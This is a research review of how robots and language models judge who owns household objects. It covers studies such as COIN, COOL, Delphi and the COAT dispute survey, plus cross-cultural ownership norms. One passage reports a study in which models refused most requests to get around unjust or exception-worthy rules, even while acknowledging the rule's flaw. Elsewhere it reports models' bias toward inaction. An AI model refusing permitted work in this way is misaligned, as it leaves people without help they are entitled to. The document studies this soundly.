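COIN sets an object's scores based on a resident's answer and does not revise them later, so if a resident claims somebody else's laptop, the robot will keep recording that resident as its owner. The prompt that interprets the answer includes the question, the reply and the list of residents, but not who is speaking, so "mine" is ambiguous unless something in the question identifies the speaker. In ActOwL, Hashimoto and colleagues identify the speaker by combining face recognition, the direction of the voice and the context. This establishes whom "mine" refers to, but not whether the claim is true.

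COIN also gives the same entry to objects that the robot should treat differently. If the resident says that the scarf belongs to a visiting aunt, or that she doesn't know whose it is, the prompt tells or allows the model to mark every resident as a non-owner. An object that nobody owns would be recorded the same way. But the robot should keep the aunt's scarf, should ask somebody else about a scarf whose owner is unknown, and may perhaps throw away an object that nobody owns.

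People can also volunteer information about what they own. In *An Interactive Learning Framework for Item Ownership Relationship in Service Robots*, Hu, Ge and colleagues (2023) proposed a robot that learns who owns what by detecting contact between people and objects and by letting users show it their belongings. The learning has four stages, designed to handle changes of owner. Showing a robot a cup is quick, and the user decides when to do it, but the robot can't choose to learn about the objects it finds hardest. Hu and colleagues left the evaluation for later work, so the proposal offers no evidence that contact and showing are enough for a robot to learn ownership reliably.

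### Watching instead of asking

Huber and colleagues tested COOL on a four-legged Spot robot in an office. COOL responds to uncertainty by looking again, and never asks anyone who owns an object. The robot records who handles which object, where and when, and a language model uses these records whenever someone gives an instruction such as "Find Simba's backpack". The model can classify an object as owned by one person, shared by several, or having an unknown owner. It is instructed to give more weight to drinking from a cup or using it than to holding it, and little weight to standing nearby.

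Because the robot works out the owner again for each request, new evidence can change its answer. The same language model decides whether the robot should stay in a room or move to another where people are more likely to be handling things. In simulated offices, COOL detected changes in rooms more accurately than eight other strategies while moving much less than most of them. Huber and colleagues didn't test whether choosing rooms this way improved the robot's judgments about ownership.

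COOL's best-known result is probably its 100% accuracy on ownership questions. The test had 79 questions about one simulated office day, and the robot had a perfect record of events. Only five questions were about ownership. A system that was right 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts, so this result is weak evidence of high accuracy. Without records of people handling objects, COOL got 33% of the ownership questions right. This suggests that it needs those records, but the evidence is again only five questions.

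A better test used three hours of sitcom footage, in which characters pass things around and change clothes. The system had to recognise the people and objects itself, and it answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. Accuracy was still 81% when Huber and colleagues deleted 40% of the system's observations, but it fell to 50% in a test that systematically swapped people's identities. The system can apparently miss many events and still identify the owner, as long as it correctly identifies the people in the events it does see.

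In the real office, the robot navigated to the right object in 37 of 40 runs that required it to know the owner. Each test associated the object with only one person, so the robot had to match people to objects but didn't have to tell owners from borrowers. COOL would probably have trouble with that distinction, because it is instructed to label an object "shared" when the evidence is spread across several people. If Ben borrows Ann's mug often enough, the robot may label it as shared. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing can leave ownership uncertain, and suggest that the robot ask clarification questions.

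A robot that learns ownership by watching people interrupts them less, but it needs a long record of their behaviour. To learn that a mug is Ann's, COOL stores when and where she drank from it, along with data it can use to recognise her again. Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone they recorded and recommend limits on access and storage. COIN also relies on a usage history. A robot that asked more and recorded less would hold less information about the residents' habits, which some of them might prefer.

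### Whose cup it is and who may use it

These systems all use ownership to identify objects, not to infer permission. For example, "my cup" means the cup that belongs to the speaker. If Mary says "bring me Tom's cup", a correct record of its owner helps the robot find the cup, but nothing in COIN makes the robot consider whether Tom would mind. The answer to a question such as "Whose cup is this?" also doesn't tell the robot whether it may wash the cup, lend it to a guest or throw it away.

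The usage history contains some evidence about permission. If Tom has borrowed Bob's tablet every evening for months, in front of Bob and without objection, Bob probably allows it. COIN tries to identify the owner despite such borrowing, but it has no way to represent the permission. A robot could keep two scores for each resident, one for owning the tablet and one for being allowed to use it. The permission score would also have to depend on the act, because Bob may let Tom watch films on the tablet but not sell it.

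The flaw in the guarantee matters more when an object has co-owners. To fetch the games console for Mary, the robot may only need to know that she is one of its owners. To give the console away, the robot would presumably need Tom's agreement too, and a set guaranteed to contain at least one owner could leave him out. To get permission to give away a shared object, the robot needs the version of the guarantee that COIN states but doesn't provide.

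The decision to ask should also depend on what the robot is about to do. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a cup isn't Mary's, and the penalty for interrupting someone is 1 point. If the penalty for bringing Mary the wrong cup is 2 points, the expected penalty for not asking is 0.2, so the robot should just bring it. If she tells it to throw the cup away and the penalty for a mistake is 50 points, the expected penalty is 5, so it should ask. COIN doesn't include the action in its calculation and asks about each object in advance, even a sofa, which nobody will tell it to fetch.

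The robot could avoid many of these questions by waiting until it needs the information to act, then asking something like "May I throw this cup away?" Software agents face the same choice before they delete a file. The robot still needs a good guess about the owner so that it asks someone entitled to answer. If it believes that Tom's cup is Mary's, it will ask Mary, who may give it permission to throw away Tom's cup.

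## Language models and people judging the same ownership disputes

COIN and COOL use a language model to judge who owns a household object, and their designers scored the model against owners fixed in advance. That method fails when two people each have a reasonable claim to the same object, because there is no agreed owner to score against. Researchers can instead present the same dispute to people and models and compare their answers.

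### Delphi and the neighbour's windows

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers about everyday situations. Delphi answered that killing a bear was wrong, but that killing a bear to save a child was okay. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of situations not in its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues list bias and cultural insensitivity among Delphi's failures. Delphi also had difficulty with excusable crimes; Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of stealing money to feed one's hungry children.

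Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested in *When to Make Exceptions* whether language models can predict when people would allow someone to break a rule. One of the three rules was not to interfere with another person's property. In the cases for this rule, a stranger offers a man money to do something to his neighbour's property without permission, such as painting the mailbox blue or breaking all the windows. The offers range from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger threatens to kill the man's son if he refuses. Sixty US residents judged each case. Breaking the windows for $100 was acceptable to 3% of them, while 87% accepted painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save the son.

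Most people said no in 43 of the 54 property cases. A program that always answers no would therefore get 80% of the cases right. Its F1 score, averaged over the two answers in proportion to how common they are, would be 70.6. Delphi also scored 70.6, so it almost certainly answered no every time. GPT-3 scored 72.6, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 70.0.

Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer a series of questions before giving its verdict, such as what the rule is for and who would gain or lose if Hank broke it. This raised the score from 53.9 to 64.5 over all three rules, but only from 70.0 to 70.7 on the property cases. One reason may be that weighing Hank's offer against his neighbour's loss requires a fairly good idea of that loss, and InstructGPT was bad at estimating how much money an owner would want in return for the damage. Its average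 error on those estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about two and a half times as large as for ordinary actions.

### Dividing 100 points

These models are now several generations old. Xiao and colleagues tested newer ones in the Competing Ownership Attribution Task (COAT), a set of 42 disputes with two to four claimants each. Judges divide 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belongs to each. The 108 participants in China and 24 model configurations (models with particular settings) each judged all 42 disputes. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to several released in 2026. Each configuration judged every dispute five times, in separate conversations and without giving reasons.

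To compare two answers, Xiao and colleagues use total variation distance, which is the share of the points one would have to move to turn one answer into the other:

d(p, q) = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

If one person divides the points 90 to 10 and another 70 to 30, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Similarity is 1 minus the average distance over all disputes.

A separate measure, normalised entropy, describes how evenly a single answer divides the points. It is 0 if one claimant gets everything and 1 if all claimants get the same amount. Xiao and colleagues also sorted the disputes by the pattern of answers. In a *global consensus*, the answers cluster around one judgment. In a *local consensus*, they form stable groups that disagree. *Diffuse* answers do neither.

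| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within the group | 0.700 | 0.829 |
| Similarity between people and models | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Average entropy of an answer | 0.506 | 0.788 |
| Disputes with global consensus | 18 | 28 |
| Disputes with local consensus | 14 | 5 |
| Disputes with diffuse answers | 10 | 9 |

A model's answer is thus about as close to a participant's as another participant's answer would be. This does not establish human-level judgment, because a model that agreed with nobody could achieve the same result. Suppose half the participants give all the points to Ann and half give them all to Ben. Two participants chosen at random agree completely half the time and disagree completely the other half, so their average similarity is 0.5. A model that always splits the points equally is halfway between the two groups, so its similarity to every participant is also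 0.5.

A model could score above a similarity of 0.700. If three people give Ann 60, 70 and 80 points, their answers differ from each other by 13 points on average, but the middle answer of 70 differs from the three answers by an average of only 7. A model that always gave the typical human answer would usually be closer to people than they are to each other, but the models in COAT were not.

The entropy figures suggest that models tend towards compromise. In a dispute between two people, an entropy of 0.788 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, and 0.506 to about 89 to 11. However, participants and models received different instructions, which could account for some of the difference in entropy. Participants read that they could give all the points to one party, and that a party with no claim could receive 0. The models' prompt includes neither statement, only a request to allocate the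 points among the parties. Participants also read that belonging means ownership, as distinct from possessing, using or looking after a thing, and the models' prompt omits this explanation.

The greater similarity among models is probably real, because it remained when Xiao and colleagues compared single answers instead of averaging each model's five. But its size is uncertain because participants judged each dispute only once, so differences in their views can't be separated from haste or careless use of the slider. The models' repeated answers make it possible to check how much of their variation is inconsistency. Answers from different configurations were about 1.8 times as far apart as repeated answers from the same one.

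### The sword, the tent and the amber

In 14 disputes, Xiao and colleagues found that people's judgments fell into stable groups, which random variation would not produce. The table gives each group's typical answer, or the typical answer of everyone if there was a consensus.

| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sword forged from someone else's iron | The maker | 14 or 70 | 70 |
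| A tent that a couple shared | The partner who bought it | 51 or 100 | 70 |
| Amber that a wave took from its discoverer | The later finder | 100 | 40 or 70 |
| A rabbit woven from someone else's grass | The maker | 90 | 80 |
| A cottage that someone else moved into | The previous owner | 89 | 45 |
| A piano donated for a music class that was cancelled | The donor | 85 | 15 or 60 |
| A phone number reassigned by mistake | The first user | 0, 50 or 100 | 25 |

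For the iron sword, the models typically favour the maker, as did the larger group of participants. A minority thought the sword belonged mostly to whoever supplied the iron. If someone in that minority consulted several models, they would probably get the same opposing answer each time and might take the agreement for independent confirmation.

For the tent, the models' typical answer was a 70 to 30 split in the buyer's favor, which lies between two human views. One group of participants thought the partners owned the tent about equally, and the other thought it belonged entirely to the buyer. If the other partner tells a household robot to give the tent away, the robot should ask the buyer first under either view. If the buyer gives the order, the first group would expect the robot to ask the other partner, but the second would not. The models' split doesn't determine which view the robot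 should follow.

The models disagreed about the amber dispute, although people did not. In this dispute, one person digs a piece of amber out of wet sand on a public beach, but a wave washes it away before she can pick it up. A second person, who knows nothing of this, finds it nearby and takes it. The typical participant gave the second person everything, apparently because the first had never possessed the amber. One group of models gave the first person 30 points and the other gave her 60, as if uncovering the amber had earned her a share.

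No dispute split both people and models into rival groups. Of the 14 disputes that divided people, the models agreed on a single judgment in 11 and gave diffuse answers in the other three. This is only weak evidence that models split specifically where people don't. If the five disputes that divided the models had been chosen at random from the 42, there would still be a 12% chance that none of them was among the 14.

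People agreed with one another about the amber, the cottage and the piano, but the models' judgments did not match theirs. It is harder to tell whether the models can detect disagreement among people, because they had to give a single division of the points. An answer of 50 to 50 could mean either that Ann and Ben each own half or that people would disagree about who the owner is. Xiao and colleagues suggest asking models directly how human answers would be distributed.

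They also used energy distance to compare each model's five answers with the full spread of human answers. Zero is a perfect match, but even five answers drawn from the participants would score about 0.09 on average, because so few answers cannot reproduce the full spread. The models averaged 0.336. The models were closest to people on disputes about who had made or contributed to something (0.233) and furthest from them on transfers (0.509), which included sales by someone who didn't own the thing and gifts whose purpose was not fulfilled.

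Qwen 3.8 Max was the closest model overall, at 0.187. It is Chinese, like the participants, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (0.312) was further off than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.281).

### Gold and what the neighbours think

A model could agree with people about one dispute by luck, so it also helps to check whether its answers change as theirs do when the circumstances change. From the grass rabbit to the gold necklace, the maker's share fell by 21 points in the models' answers and 43 points in people's, a difference of 22 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 29).

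Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models may place more consistent emphasis on creative work, while people are more sensitive to the value of the material. The models' tendency to compromise is a simpler explanation. If a model weighed gold as people do, then moved every answer halfway towards an equal split, its answers would fall by about 21.5 points. This explanation doesn't fit all the results, since it predicts that the models would typically give the rabbit's maker 70 points, and they gave 80. It would still be worth ruling out before concluding that models undervalue gold.

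Some of the disputes differ in whether other people regard the later holder of a thing as its owner. When they do, the models gave the holder 16 points more, while people gave the holder about 4 points fewer. Compromise cannot explain the models' response to this public recognition. The human result is somewhat surprising, because *Social Validation Influences Individuals' Judgments about Ownership*, the earlier experiment this comparison draws on, concluded that people do take account of whether others acknowledge a claim. The COAT disputes differ in other details as well, so recognition may not be what lowered the human scores.

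For an AI that manages other people's property, giving too much weight to recognition would be a dangerous error. If Ben has used Ann's mug for so long that the whole office calls it his, a model with this tendency would become more willing to let him give it away, although Ann has agreed to nothing. (How far a person's arguments can shift a model's verdict is a further question.)

Judging by their answers, models and people may also have disagreed about what counts as a living thing. Some disputes were between an original owner and someone who had looked after the property for a long time. When the property was a companion robot, models gave the carer more points than people did. Models gave the robot's carer about 4 points more than a plant's carer, while people gave the robot's carer about 11 points fewer than the plant's.

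### Finders and landowners

In another COAT dispute, a landowner asks a man to till her field, and his machinery uncovers a jar of old coins she did not know was there. The jar might belong to him because he found it, or to her because it was in her land.

In *Ownership Dilemmas* (2017), DeScioli, Karpoff and De Freitas tested whether people's judgments of disputes between finders and landowners follow three principles from property law. People were more likely to favour the finder if the object lay in a public space than in a private one, in line with the law. There was mixed evidence that they were less likely to favour a finder who worked for the landowner. Whether the object was above or below the ground made no detectable difference.

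The jar of coins has all three features: it lies on private land, it is underground, and the finder is doing a job for the landowner. A model that awards the coins to the landowner could be relying on any of these, including how deep the coins were buried, which people seem to ignore. Which feature it relies on would matter when the same model had to judge who owns a coin found on the floor of a shared office kitchen. To find out, researchers would need versions of the dispute that change one feature at a time.

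Researchers could start with existing material. *People's Judgments About Classic Property Law Cases* reports ten studies of disputes over found objects. Some compare lost with mislaid things, the distinction that determined who kept the cash in the hotel drawer.

### Theft, borrowing, trespass and abandoned goods

A brief search found no recent test that scores models on clear-cut cases, such as a man pocketing a colleague's wallet. Delphi's 92.8% score covers everyday morality in general. Hank's treatment of his neighbour's property would be trespass in the broad sense, but the models that judged it date from 2022 or earlier. Newer evidence mostly concerns exceptional or disputed cases.

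In the Heinz dilemma, a man steals a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all eight models it tested, including GPT-5, judged the theft justified when pressed to decide, giving reasons such as the priority of life over property. So unlike Delphi, these models accept exceptions to property rules. But the Heinz dilemma is famous, and their training data probably included many discussions of it. Hank's story is a better test because Jin and colleagues chose circumstances unlikely to appear in training data.

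A model that recognises an exception to a rule might still refuse to help anyone act on it. For example, a robot might agree that Ann would want her mug moved away from a fire but still refuse to touch it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 requests. They discussed the problem with the rule in 57.5% of cases but still declined to help. The results show that models can be more cautious in what they will do than in how they judge a case. The study covers rules in general, so the refusal rate for property rules may differ.

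In COAT's borrowing dispute, someone lends a music box to an acquaintance, who pretends to own it, sells it at a normal price to a buyer with no reason for suspicion, and then disappears. For unauthorised sales like this, both people's and models' answers were spread out, but the models tended to give the original owner fewer points than people did.

A lack of consensus is unsurprising here. *The Riddle of the Good Faith Purchaser* describes the "notorious diversity" of legal systems' solutions to a related case, in which a thief sells stolen property to an innocent buyer. English law generally favours the original owner, with numerous exceptions. A model therefore has no single rule to learn, and an agent buying second-hand goods would do better to check the seller's title than to rely on its own view of who should own them.

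When someone has altered an object, people also consider how that person got it. *How you get it matters* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to side with the original owner if the person who altered the object had stolen or borrowed it, and so knew it was someone else's, than if that person had found it without knowing it had an owner. COAT's disputes about making things start with an owner who hands over the material, so they don't test whether models draw this distinction.

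In the cottage dispute, one person inherits a remote cottage and keeps the documents. Another believes it has been abandoned, moves in, and repairs and maintains it for many years, until the neighbours come to think of him as the owner. The typical participant gave the heir 89 points, and the typical model gave her 45. The models may have given too much weight to the neighbours' opinion. Or they may have taken "belongs to" to include living in a place and looking after it, since their prompt lacked the explanation that participants received.

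The models also gave a larger share than people did to someone who had found an ordinary lost object and kept it for years before its owner reappeared. When the finder had instead fed and cared for a lost dog, the models gave the finder a smaller share than people did. People apparently distinguish more sharply between keeping a thing and caring for an animal. A robot that made the same judgments as the models might be too quick to treat a visitor's forgotten scarf as the property of whoever picked it up.

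Someone can also discard another person's property by mistake. *LEGO* (2026), a paper on a legal-reasoning system of the same name, includes a question from a Chinese-language law exam about milk that a courier put in the wrong box. The neighbour who found it threw it away without checking, although the package bore the buyer's name and address. How the neighbour's conduct should be classified depends on an exception for people who receive something in good faith. All 13 systems compared with LEGO got the question wrong, but it was chosen from the 20 that only LEGO answered correctly, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. A cleaning robot would also need to learn to read the label before throwing anything away, even if it could judge the neighbour's liability correctly.

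### Twenty minutes in one country

The COAT survey took participants about 20 minutes, which leaves less than half a minute for each dispute. That is suitable for studying intuitions, but a real dispute would call for more careful judgment. In the dispute over a cottage, someone who first gave the heir 89 points might answer differently after hearing from the person who had repaired the roof. Participants also could not ask questions, though in many of these disputes the sensible first step would be to find out what the parties had agreed.

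All the participants were recruited in China, the disputes were in Chinese, and most concerned everyday objects. The disagreements are probably not unique to China, since *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* found sharp divisions among Americans too. But people elsewhere might disagree in other ways, and norms of sharing differ between societies. A model that seems to undervalue the heir's claim by Chinese standards might be closer to opinion in another country.

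The models only allocated points, so COAT does not test whether they would act on their judgments. If a model gives Ann 70 points for the tent and Ben 30, the split doesn't show whether Ben may lend the tent to a friend, or whether Ann may sell it without asking him. Xiao and colleagues propose interactive tasks to test whether a model's judgments guide what it does when claims conflict. For example, a model could first divide the points for the tent and later, in a separate conversation, control an account through which Ann orders it to sell the tent. If the model had given Ben a substantial share, it should contact him before accepting an offer.

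## Ownership and sharing norms that differ between societies

Most of the evidence for an early first-possession rule comes from children in industrialised countries, and everyone in the COAT survey came from one country. A household robot trained on such judgments might work for a farming family in Kenya or for foragers in the Congo Basin. Researchers have run similar experiments in other societies, and anthropologists have described communities where anyone who has food must share it when asked.

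### When children begin to favour the first holder

Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015), in *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, tested 112 Kikuyu children aged five to nine in rural central Kenya and 24 five-year-olds in Leipzig. Most Kikuyu families in the area own land, but the children have few things of their own. They share clothes with their siblings and make toys such as balls out of rags. Each child watched six silent videos in which one woman and then another played with a ball or a necklace. At the end the object lay between the women, and the child pointed to the one they thought owned it.

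In the table, a child follows a rule if they gave the same kind of answer at least five times out of six. The last row was added for this report and shows the results expected from random pointing. The last-holder figure for Kikuyu five-year-olds was calculated by subtracting the group's other two figures from the total.

| Group | Chose the first holder | Chose the last holder | No consistent choice |
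|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu, age 5 | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| Kikuyu, age 9 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| German, age 5 | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Guessing | 11% | 11% | 78% |

The youngest Kikuyu children followed the first-possession rule barely more often than chance. They knew who had the object first but did not take that as a reason to call her the owner. When the experimenters showed 20 of them the videos again five months later and asked who had had the object first, they were right 81% of the time.

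The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference in five-year-olds' answers was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the German group's average was not reliably above chance. No group reliably chose the first holder of the necklace. The rise with age among the Kikuyu is better supported (p = 0.003).

Kanngiesser and colleagues speculate that children with few possessions get less practice controlling who uses things. They also note that the videos tested judgments about strangers. A Kikuyu five-year-old might still insist on "I had it first" in a quarrel with a brother. The result therefore counts against an innate rule for judging other people's disputes, but not against every innate tendency.

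### Finding a thing and working on it

Rochat, Robbins and colleagues told stories to 176 children aged three and five at seven sites (*Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, 2014). The children came from a richer and a poorer group in Atlanta, a preschool in Shanghai, an island village in Vanuatu, and three groups in Brazil, including street children in Recife. In each story two dolls fought over a toy, and only the background to the fight changed.

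| Doll with the supposed claim | Share of children who named it as owner |
|---|---|
| It made the toy | 84% |
| It had always lived near the toy | 76% |
| It was poor and the other doll was rich | 66% |
| It grabbed the toy first, but the other doll saw it first | 48% |
| It sat on the child's left (control) | 53% |

Rochat and colleagues had expected first contact to be the most universal rule, but it did no better than the control. However, in their story each doll was first in some way, so the children may have accepted the rule but been unable to apply it. Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that a toy lying about looks like someone else has lost it. That would fit their results from Kunming, China, where preschoolers favoured the finder of a shell or a piece of wood.

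The idea that people own what they make is the best candidate for an ownership rule that children everywhere adopt. By age five, most children at every site said the toy in the story belonged to its maker, from 11 of 14 in Vanuatu to all of those at a private day-care centre in Rio de Janeiro. But the maker had also handled the toy first and knew it best, and nobody else had supplied the material, so no other character had a serious claim to it.

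In one version of a story by Li and colleagues, one character finds a shell and another turns it into a whistle. Three-year-olds gave the whistle to the finder, four-year-olds were split, and five- and six-year-olds gave it to the maker. When the second character only played with the shell, every age group favoured the finder. Li and colleagues also cite an Argentine study in which children aged four to eight favoured the finder over the maker. They describe another experiment in which one agent picked up a blank sheet of paper and another drew on it. Most British four-year-olds gave the paper to the one who drew, while Chinese and Japanese four-year-olds favoured neither.

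Kanngiesser, Itakura and Hood compared Japan and Britain in *The effect of labour on ownership decisions in two cultures* (2014). When participants made objects themselves, Japanese preschoolers assigned ownership to the maker, but Japanese adults did not. When they watched videos of a dispute between a maker and the owner of the materials, the Japanese adults sided with the maker and the preschoolers did not. British preschoolers and adults both gave weight to the maker's work in the videos. A robot therefore can't use a single weight for labour in Japan, because the weight people give it depends on their age and on whether they are a party to the dispute.

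### One history, two owners

The shell story shows what this means for a learned model. Person A finds a shell and person B carves it into a whistle. The model gives each fact a weight in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A is the owner. With made-up weights of 2 for finding and 1 for labour, the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so

P(A owns it) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

With weights of 0.5 for finding and 1.5 for labour, the log-odds are −1 and the probability is 0.27, so the robot would now hand the whistle to B.

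Nothing in the history of events tells the robot which weights apply. Only people's verdicts on such cases can distinguish the two sets.

### Who has to share, and who may agree

Even when societies agree on who owns something, they may differ on whether the owner must share it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) reports on fieldwork in two villages in the Republic of the Congo where two peoples with very different norms live side by side. The BaYaka, who are foragers, practise demand sharing, in which anyone may ask for a portion of what another person has and that person must give it. Among the Bandongo, who fish and farm, resources are the private property of the family. Families barter or sell to each other and keep track of debts.

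When a Bandongo villager hires a BaYaka hunter, the hunter gets the head, tail and guts of the animal, plus a gift agreed in advance, such as a headlamp. The two peoples inherit overlapping sections of forest and manage them jointly. People can take quarrels about unfair shares to a council meeting.

Demand sharing changes which rights come with ownership. A BaYaka woman's basket of yams is hers in the sense that her neighbours have to ask her for them. But she mostly lacks the right to refuse, which preschoolers in Western experiments treat as an owner's main right. A robot could identify her as the owner with a probability of 0.99 and still behave badly by guarding the yams from her neighbours.

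Societies also differ on who is entitled to give consent. *Contested Universals* (Espinoza, 2023) compares Achuar adults in Ecuador with an online sample of Americans, in work done with the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett. The Americans strongly favoured the first possessor of both hunted animals and land. The Achuar favoured the first possessor of game only weakly, and for land they put use ahead of first possession. If one person cleared a plot and another now farms it, a robot that followed the American pattern would ask permission from the person who cleared it, who is the wrong person by Achuar standards.

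Espinoza also describes "first comer" principles in West Africa, which sound like first possession but give land to a lineage. Other rules determine what each member may do with it. The robot might correctly identify the first family and still not know which relative could give it permission to dig.

Predictions of such norms from the type of society have often been wrong. Rochat and colleagues let children split some of the toys in half, and expected this most in Vanuatu, where village life is communal. Splitting was rarest there, at 3.4%, while 42% of the Shanghai children split a toy at least once. (The Vanuatu figure is too low to be a share of 24 children, so it is probably a share of trials and not strictly comparable.) Local informants explained that the Vanuatu children would not dare to break something an adult had given them. If so, the test measured respect for adults more than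 views about sharing, and a machine that learned from the same behaviour could confuse the two.

Adults in different small-scale societies also share differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Barrett and Haley note in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar* that the Machiguenga, Quichua and Hadza made some of the lowest offers on record, while the Ache and Achuar, who also live in small groups with little market trade, tended towards even splits.

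### What seems to be shared

Boyer calls ownership universal in human societies, and none of this evidence contradicts him. Even under the BaYaka rule, someone has the food and others must ask for it. Espinoza compares ownership to language, which all human groups have, although specific rules that every group follows are much harder to find.

A few specific findings recur across societies. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite interviews in which children in North American cities, Israeli cities and kibbutzim all linked owning a thing with control over it. American and Chinese five-year-olds both objected to copying another person's idea, according to *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*. In a survey of 12 societies, Espinoza found that people gave stronger rights over knowledge when somebody had invented it, which fits the children's preference for makers.

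A robot can reasonably start by assuming that people may have claims on a thing it finds, and that whoever made the thing is worth asking. But several people may share a claim, and even a sole claimant may not be free to refuse a request for it.

### Whose norms a language model reproduces

A language model learns from text from many places, so how much weight it gives to finding, labour and use when judging ownership could resemble that of any society or none. The tests described so far compared models mainly with people in the United States and China, so a good score is evidence of agreement with those people only.

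Xiao and colleagues compared answers from 24 configurations of models from several developers with those of 108 people recruited in a single country. They identified 18 statistical dimensions that account for 80% of the variation in the people's answers. The models' answers varied less than the people's on all 18, and their total variance was about a third of the human figure. This suggests that switching to another company's model is unlikely to supply the norms of another society.

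The models' averages also differed from the participants' on several of these dimensions, but that doesn't make the models wrong for every society. In the cottage dispute, the models gave much more than the Chinese participants did to the man who had moved in and maintained the place. This resembles the Achuar judgments about land, though the Achuar participants judged different cases and the resemblance may be accidental.

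A better test would keep the events fixed and change only the society. Researchers could tell a model that A found the shell and B carved it, set the story in Kunming, Buenos Aires or an Achuar village, and compare its answers with those of people who live there. They would also need to test what the model does when nobody mentions the norm. A model trained on some anthropology can probably define demand sharing, but might still refuse requests for yams when it manages a BaYaka family's stores.

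### Learning locally, asking and the stricter norm

A robot could learn its weights from the people around it. In the shell example, a verdict for the carver is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, times as likely under the second set of weights as under the first. Starting from even odds, four such verdicts in a row would favor the second set by 55 to 1. The robot would therefore need very little data, provided that the verdicts are independent and come from the right people. In the Kunming kindergarten, for example, four three-year-olds would probably have taught the robot the opposite of what four six-year-olds would have.

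"Local" is also hard to define where BaYaka and Bandongo are neighbours. The robot would need to store norms for pairs of people, since a Bandongo farmer owes different things to his in-laws, to another family and to a BaYaka hunter. People can handle these differences. In Lew-Levy and colleagues' sharing game, children's choices came to match those of adults in middle childhood, both when sharing within their own group and when sharing with the other. Bunce (2020) found in the Amazon that people can learn to deal with another group while keeping their own norms.

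How a community teaches its norms also affects what a robot can learn from it. The BaYaka adults whom Lew-Levy and colleagues interviewed had mostly learned to share by observation and imitation, while the Bandongo adults had mostly learned by instruction. BaYaka adults seldom single out an offender. Instead, they blame a failed hunt on improper sharing or mock selfishness in satirical performances. A robot like Baxter, which relies on people calling out "that's mine!", would get few useful corrections from them. A robot that learned everything in one Bandongo household would learn that family's view of the forest, including any claims its BaYaka neighbours dispute.

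Asking avoids some of these errors but interrupts people, and the robot must already know whom to ask, which varies between societies. In some societies, if a robot asks Ann for her spare mug on Ben's behalf, she can decline. Under demand sharing, the same request creates an obligation, so a yes shows that she knows the norm but reveals little about whether she wanted to part with the mug. A robot that asked often could take all of a household's food without ever acting against a refusal.

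The remaining option is to adopt the stricter norm wherever the candidates conflict. This works well for acts that nobody can undo. If discarding someone's property is again 20 times as bad as leaving rubbish, the robot should obey an order from A to throw the whistle away only if the probability that B owns it is below about 0.05. That probability is 0.27 under one set of weights and 0.73 under the other, so the robot should consult B either way and doesn't need to find out which society it is in. The drawback is that the robot asks one more question and sometimes keeps a whistle it could have thrown away.

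A robot can't resolve conflicts over sharing by following the stricter norm, because the norms require opposite acts. If a BaYaka neighbour asks a robot in a Bandongo kitchen for some of the family's smoked fish, the robot may violate his norms by refusing or the family's by handing it over. Doing nothing amounts to refusing. The robot would do better to fetch a member of the family, who knows what the household and the neighbour owe each other.

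## How wording, argument and claimed rights change a model's judgment

Even people who follow the same norms will word a request to a robot differently, argue with its answer and claim rights they may not have. Suppose Ben asks a robot to throw away Ann's mug, and the model judges that it may not. If Ben only rewords his request, the judgment should stay the same. If he points out that the mug is cracked, that reason might justify a different judgment. If he says "it's mine" or "Ann said I could", his claim is evidence, and its value depends on how often people make such claims falsely.

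A model that changes its verdict in response to new wording, an argument or a claimed right may be reasoning well in one of these cases and badly in another, so counting changed answers does not show whether its concept of ownership is stable. Most experiments on such changes use other moral dilemmas or factual questions, so applying their results to property is partly guesswork.

### Turning the question round

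Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested 285 Americans and four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" could reverse their advice. In a follow-up with 474 people and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, the models' answers varied with the wording, while people's stayed fairly stable. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong.

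A model biased towards answering "no" might say no both to "Is it all right to throw away Ann's mug?" and to "Is it wrong to throw away Ann's mug?" These answers contradict each other, since the first implies that throwing the mug away is wrong and the second implies that it isn't. Someone who tested a robot using this model with only the first question would think the mug was safe.

The preference for doing nothing is harder to spot, because respecting property usually means leaving things alone. A model could pass every test about Ann's mug simply by favouring inaction. A good test would need cases where the owner's rights require action, such as returning a mug that the robot has borrowed.

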